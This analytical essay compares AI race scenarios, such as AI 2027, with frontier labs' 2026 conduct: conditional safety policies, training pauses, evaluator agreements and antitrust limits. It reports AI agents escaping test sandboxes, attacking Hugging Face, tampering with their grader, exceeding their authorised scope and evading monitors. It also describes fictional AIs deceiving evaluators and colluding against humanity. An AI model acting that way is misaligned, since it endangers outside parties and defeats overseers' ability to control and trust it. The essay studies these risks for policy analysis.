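AI 2027 also shows the danger of having only one leader. After the merger, some of the people in charge of OpenBrain fantasise about taking over the world, and they could do so by secretly making the AI loyal to themselves. The committee's main protection is a rule that every member can read every other member's conversations with the AI. People in the industry have long had this fear. AI 2027 cites an email in which Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the company existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which they worried Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create.

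Several companies limit one another's power only if their models are close in capability. A rival six months behind OpenBrain in the autumn of 2027 has a model that would be almost useless against Agent-4, and five such rivals would not be much better. A close race therefore makes it hard for OpenBrain to pause, but it also keeps OpenBrain from dominating everyone else.

Close rivals can also check each other's claims. Elara-3 in Veld's scenario is nearly as capable as Agent-4 and can therefore test it, whereas OpenBrain has only the older Agent-3 to monitor Agent-4. Even so, Agent-4 is clever enough to make an honest evaluator look suspicious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy, so rivals may not be able to check each other's claims without an order from the president.

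Veld adds that having more companies makes AI systems more varied, and so makes it more likely that at least one is aligned. If each of three companies had an independent 30% chance of aligning its AI, there would be a 66% chance that at least one succeeded and a 97% chance that at least one failed. Whether this is better than a single company with a 30% chance depends on whether the aligned AI can restrain the others, and Veld is unsure. The companies' chances also aren't independent, because they use similar methods and may make the same mistakes.

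An aligned AI would have more trouble if the other AIs joined forces against it. In AI 2027's race ending, the American and Chinese AIs make a secret deal at humanity's expense, and something similar happens in Veld's scenario. Gatlen doubts that such deals would work, because the weaker AI could not verify that the stronger one was keeping the deal, and combining their goals in a successor might be impossible. He thinks they might prefer to fight, which would keep them from uniting against people but would still endanger anyone nearby.

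Competition for customers could also mean the public is warned earlier. Veld's companies release powerful models because they need the money. One model removes a safety check from a hospital's software, and four patients die. Congress then requires companies to hand over their models for testing, so the government is better prepared when the memo about Agent-4 leaks. This warning comes only after people have died, but OpenBrain's customers in AI 2027 get no warning until a whistleblower goes to the press.

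Veld's story ends better for humanity than AI 2027's race ending. People survive and keep a quarter of the universe's resources, and two misaligned AIs get the rest. This is only weak evidence that having several leaders helps, because Veld also assumed that alignment was slightly easier and that the government reacted more competently. He gave little weight to the extra pressure of a close race because AI 2027's OpenBrain already uses only 3% of its computing power for alignment. A leader that started out more careful would have more alignment work to cut under that pressure. Kokotajlo commented that the scenario's rush to a treaty was a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he said similar things often happen in his group's exercises.

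### Stopping together

Even if each company would lose too much by pausing alone, several might still pause together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the usual objection that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. They argue that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. A company that speeds up to protect its lead may therefore have less time without being any further ahead.

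A leader also has less to give up when the race is close. In AI 2027's race ending, the president refuses a pause because America is winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states and finds the same pattern. When both are confident that someone can build superintelligence and neither fears a catastrophe enough, the leader becomes self-confident and the other becomes desperate. In the model, a mutual pause is more stable when winning brings a smaller advantage, and pausing makes sense in more cases when there is moderate doubt that the technology is possible.

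Even a tie may not lead to a pause, though. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain and DeepCent have equally capable AIs in December 2027 but still fail to agree on one. OpenBrain has five times the hardware, so it can expect to win from a level start. Neither government wants to be seen to give in, and neither trusts the technology for checking that the other has stopped. Better verification might help, and the Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends building a data centre whose work outsiders can fully verify, along with test sites and prizes for the necessary technology. By July 2026, AI companies seemed to want an option like this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that they did not want a pause yet but wanted to be able to slow down later with a third party's support.

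An agreement to slow down is harder with more competitors, however close the race is. If each company independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, two companies will both keep it 81% of the time and five only 59% of the time. Each extra company also needs monitoring. A joint pause is therefore easiest when few companies are at the front, they are close to each other, and everyone else is well behind.

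That was roughly the position in August 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were close together and Google and the Chinese developers were five to six months behind. If their rivals' unreleased models were no better than their public ones, the two leaders could have paused together for the three months that OpenBrain needs to replace Agent-4 and still had a lead of two or three months. If only one had paused, it would have fallen behind the other. If Google was back within weeks of the leaders by November, as one coding test suggests, the same pause would have required three companies to agree.

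## How the companies acted in 2026 with rivals close behind

In the race models, a company with a rival close behind takes fewer precautions than one with a long lead. OpenAI and Anthropic were close together for most of 2026, so their conduct that year tests the prediction. Both had written safety rules that required less of them if a rival was near or careless. Both stopped some of their training that summer, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI stopped again in September and dropped a release it had planned for October. The stops were short, and at the end of November neither company had clearly lost ground because of them.

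### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Since 2023 Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original rules, which required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. The requirement applied regardless of what other companies were doing.

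On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier commitment with one that depends on its lead. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic will delay development and release if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The delay will last until Anthropic can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

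Anthropic's reason was that one company couldn't keep the world safe by stopping alone. If others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

The bar for "highly capable" is high. In February, it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic's models qualify only if they can replace all its researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. A steady pace doesn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI help. Anthropic judged that Mythos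 Preview was below the February bar, so the promise did not apply to that model.

Even above the bar, the promise would rarely require Anthropic to wait in a close race. It doesn't put a number on "soon" or "significant", and a rival usually matches a new level on Epoch's index in about two months, which may count as soon. OpenBrain wouldn't have had to give up Agent-4 under this rule either, because DeepCent already had a model that made its algorithmic research ten times faster.

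If every competitor with a highly capable model can show that its risks are contained, Anthropic also promises to match their safety and to delay its own models until it does. The promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't show this, which is more likely when there are more of them. In April the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. That addition is sensible, but outsiders could hardly ever show that Anthropic had broken it.

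People disagreed about how much had changed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider who took much of the responsibility for the new version pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its rules, and had warned that it might do so if others made no similar commitments. A commenter replied that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was still a "massive" change. The commenter seems right about the practical effect, because Anthropic would previously have had to rewrite its rules in public to keep training, and now it can keep training under the existing rules if it no longer believes that it is well ahead.

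OpenAI's equivalent depends on what a rival does, whoever is in front. It dates from April 2025 and is part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. If another developer releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

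- OpenAI judges that "doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- OpenAI acknowledges the change in public.
- OpenAI keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to prove it.

The public acknowledgement makes this clause easier to monitor than Anthropic's, which depends on the company's own belief about its lead. But if every company had such a clause, the last condition would let all of them lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful company, and only the judgement about overall risk would prevent it. Open-weight models are a likely trigger for the clause, since anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards.

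As written, both policies fit the race models well. Anthropic's timing looks even worse, because Version 3.0 took effect the same day the company gave its staff access to Mythos Preview, its strongest model until then. But Anthropic then withheld the model from the public for 105 days, which was more cautious than either version of the policy required.

### The pauses of August and September

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when they escaped from their closed test environment. The law firm Holland & Knight describes the incident in *AI Pacing Agreements*, its guide to the legal problems of slowing AI development. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and they tried to tamper with the system grading them.

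OpenAI responded by pausing frontier training and moving resources towards safety, Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. According to the company's *Path to Astra*, the two-week pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

Anthropic had a similar problem when Claude models reached the open internet from closed cybersecurity tests and got into outside organisations' systems, as Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On 31 August Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

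OpenAI's September pause was shorter but broader. After one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and running them in-house. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

| Step | What the company stopped | Length | Rivals' releases around that time |
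|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, 13 August |
| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September |
| OpenAI, September | Training and in-house use of its most capable models | 11 days | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September; Gemini 4 Argon announced, 30 September |
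| OpenAI, autumn | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November |

OpenAI spent the 11 days on repairs. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that one flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use. OpenAI said it had found no easy way for agents to get out while hiding from its monitors.

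Outsiders could not confirm all of this. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

### What stopping cost

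OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. At the usual rate of progress, that is a loss of about one point on Epoch's index, too small to show up in any ranking because the uncertainty interval for a single model can be six points wide.

The August pause also came too late to affect the next release, Astra. The model was already producing mathematics results by 1 August, and it took first place on Epoch's index on 3 September. OpenAI used the incident as a selling point at the launch, where it described a new test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. In this test, which OpenAI designed and ran itself, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

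The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not repeat that clean result. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Shelving GPT-6.1 probably set OpenAI back more than the pauses did. GPT-6.2 Astra came out two and a half to seven weeks later than GPT-6.1 would have, depending on which day in October GPT-6.1 would have been released. In the meantime, OpenAI had only its September model to sell against Fable 5.2, which took the lead on Epoch's index. GPT-6.1 might have kept OpenAI in front for a few more weeks, or Fable 5.2 might have beaten it too.

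OpenAI was level again on at least some tests within eight days. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1,318 on a ranking of 3D modelling and Fable 5.2 scored 1,271. On the usual scale for such rankings, GPT-6.2 Astra would win about 57% of direct comparisons. OpenAI also reported a lead in office work at a fraction of the price. The two companies were about as close at the end of November as they had been in early September.

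These cases partly resemble OpenBrain's decision. In September OpenAI stopped its own staff from using its best models, and it gave up releasing GPT-6.1 because of how the model behaved. But OpenBrain has to replace a model it no longer trusts, which takes three months, while OpenAI mostly had to repair the environment around its models. A company could pause for 11 days and still keep almost any lead. OpenAI could also drop GPT-6.1 as a product without going back to a weaker model for its research.

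The two companies' summer pauses also probably overlapped. If so, each company's pause set it back less relative to the other than the number of days suggests. Similar accidents had led them into a brief joint slowdown that neither had planned.

### Calls to slow down together

In June Anthropic called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier ...", as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported. In July senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. They called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The statement is direct testimony from inside the companies that the pressure in the race models is real, though it doesn't show how often the companies gave in to it.

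Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and test their best models before releasing them or using them to train successors, but he didn't want a moratorium. His reasons were that AI was already speeding up the development of better AI and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown existing safeguards were too weak.

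Amodei proposed starting with independent evaluators inside each company, then coordinating the pace across the industry, and finally seeking cooperation between countries. A company can admit evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Anthropic promised to do so. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also publicly agreed with Amodei, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

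Altman's reply fits the hope that companies will be careful if their rivals are. But the promise was easy to match, because letting evaluators in takes far less time than delaying a model.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join the call. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he thinks AI companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. He compared them to a car maker that won't sell a faster car until it can make it safe, but doesn't give up on building better cars. The argument works for harm to customers. However, in an internal OpenAI test, agents that weren't for sale attacked Hugging Face, so customers could not have prevented the harm by refusing to buy them.

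### Limits from competition law

American law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act, the country's main competition law, forbids rivals from agreeing to reduce their combined output, and a court could treat slower AI development as reduced output. The law firm Holland & Knight considers existing exemptions for joint research only partial protection.

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of other subscribers. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which made the subscriptions worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. The agreement is only alleged, and their evidence for it is largely public statements made on 12 September.

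Lawyers disagree about how a court would view an agreement between AI companies to slow down. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies had made their position harder to defend by talking about pace, since competition economists look first at whether output falls. He thought they should have stressed shared safety procedures and presented later releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe ultimately increase output, and that the law protects restrictions that are a necessary part of a legitimate joint project.

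Competition law can also discourage a race to the bottom. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined car makers about a billion dollars after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the legal minimum. AI companies that agreed to leave out safety measures could face a similar charge.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and wanted the American government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them. The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. David Sacks, one of the president's technology advisers, called the request a pretext for a cartel.

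His suspicion has some basis, because two leading companies would gain from a rule that held everyone else back. But a joint pause by those two alone would give the companies behind them time to catch up, and either company is already free to pause by itself.

### What the companies carried out

On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Meta could sign such a pledge without accepting Amodei's case for a slower pace.

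Anthropic's first evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, was an awkward choice because Anthropic pays for the work and the two companies already run a business group together. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they review.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, addresses much of that criticism. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't block what they publish, though it can ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

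OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hoped the pilot would lead to something stronger, and OpenAI calls it a first phase.

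The difference matters for incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behaviour arose long before the model was ready for release, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo, one of OpenAI's four assessors, wants this kind of work, but its point is still valid.

The companies had therefore begun to carry out the part of Amodei's plan that each could do alone. They showed little sign of slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models within eight days of each other in November, and Fable 5.2's gain on Epoch's index was unusually large.

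### Competition, accidents and publicity

OpenAI's November release of GPT-6.2, eight days after Fable 5.2, looks like the move of a company in a race. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no models with Critical capability and that such models called for "extreme caution". According to InfoCity, OpenAI now rates both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity, including Sol, the cheap version for everyday use. GPT-6.2 Astra is also its first public model to rate High for speeding up AI development. Ordinary subscribers can use both models. OpenAI added monitoring and stricter filters, and its framework allows release with sufficient safeguards, so the release doesn't necessarily break its rules. A company without rivals might also have sold the models, but it would have had less reason to do so at that time.

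The pauses are harder to explain as part of a simple race. A company that cared only about staying ahead would have repaired its test environments while training continued. OpenAI paused training twice, the second time over an incident it said it had contained, and remained paused while Anthropic released a new model.

Publicity may explain much of this. The attack on Hugging Face affected a company outside OpenAI, and by the end of September the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to go public at valuations of a trillion dollars or more. Bergmayer suggested that companies in this position sometimes hold back because they are unsure whether investors approve. Another escape could have harmed OpenAI far more than losing 11 days of training.

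Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is better evidence of caution for its own sake, because it came in April, months before any of these incidents became public. Competition still limited its effect, since OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5, which was about as good at hacking. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 falls in between. The fault appeared in internal tests and harmed nobody outside the company, but OpenAI was already under close scrutiny when it made the decision.

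The race models leave out accidents of this size. In *Racing to the Precipice*, an unsafe AI destroys everything for every team, so the team that causes the disaster is no worse off than the others. In 2026 the failures were small enough to survive, and the company responsible lost time, faced investigations and damaged its reputation. That gave it a reason to be careful however close its rivals were, but the reason depends on somebody noticing the failure. Hugging Face could see that it was under attack, whereas in *AI 2027* nobody outside OpenBrain knows what Agent-4 may be doing until a whistleblower goes to the press.
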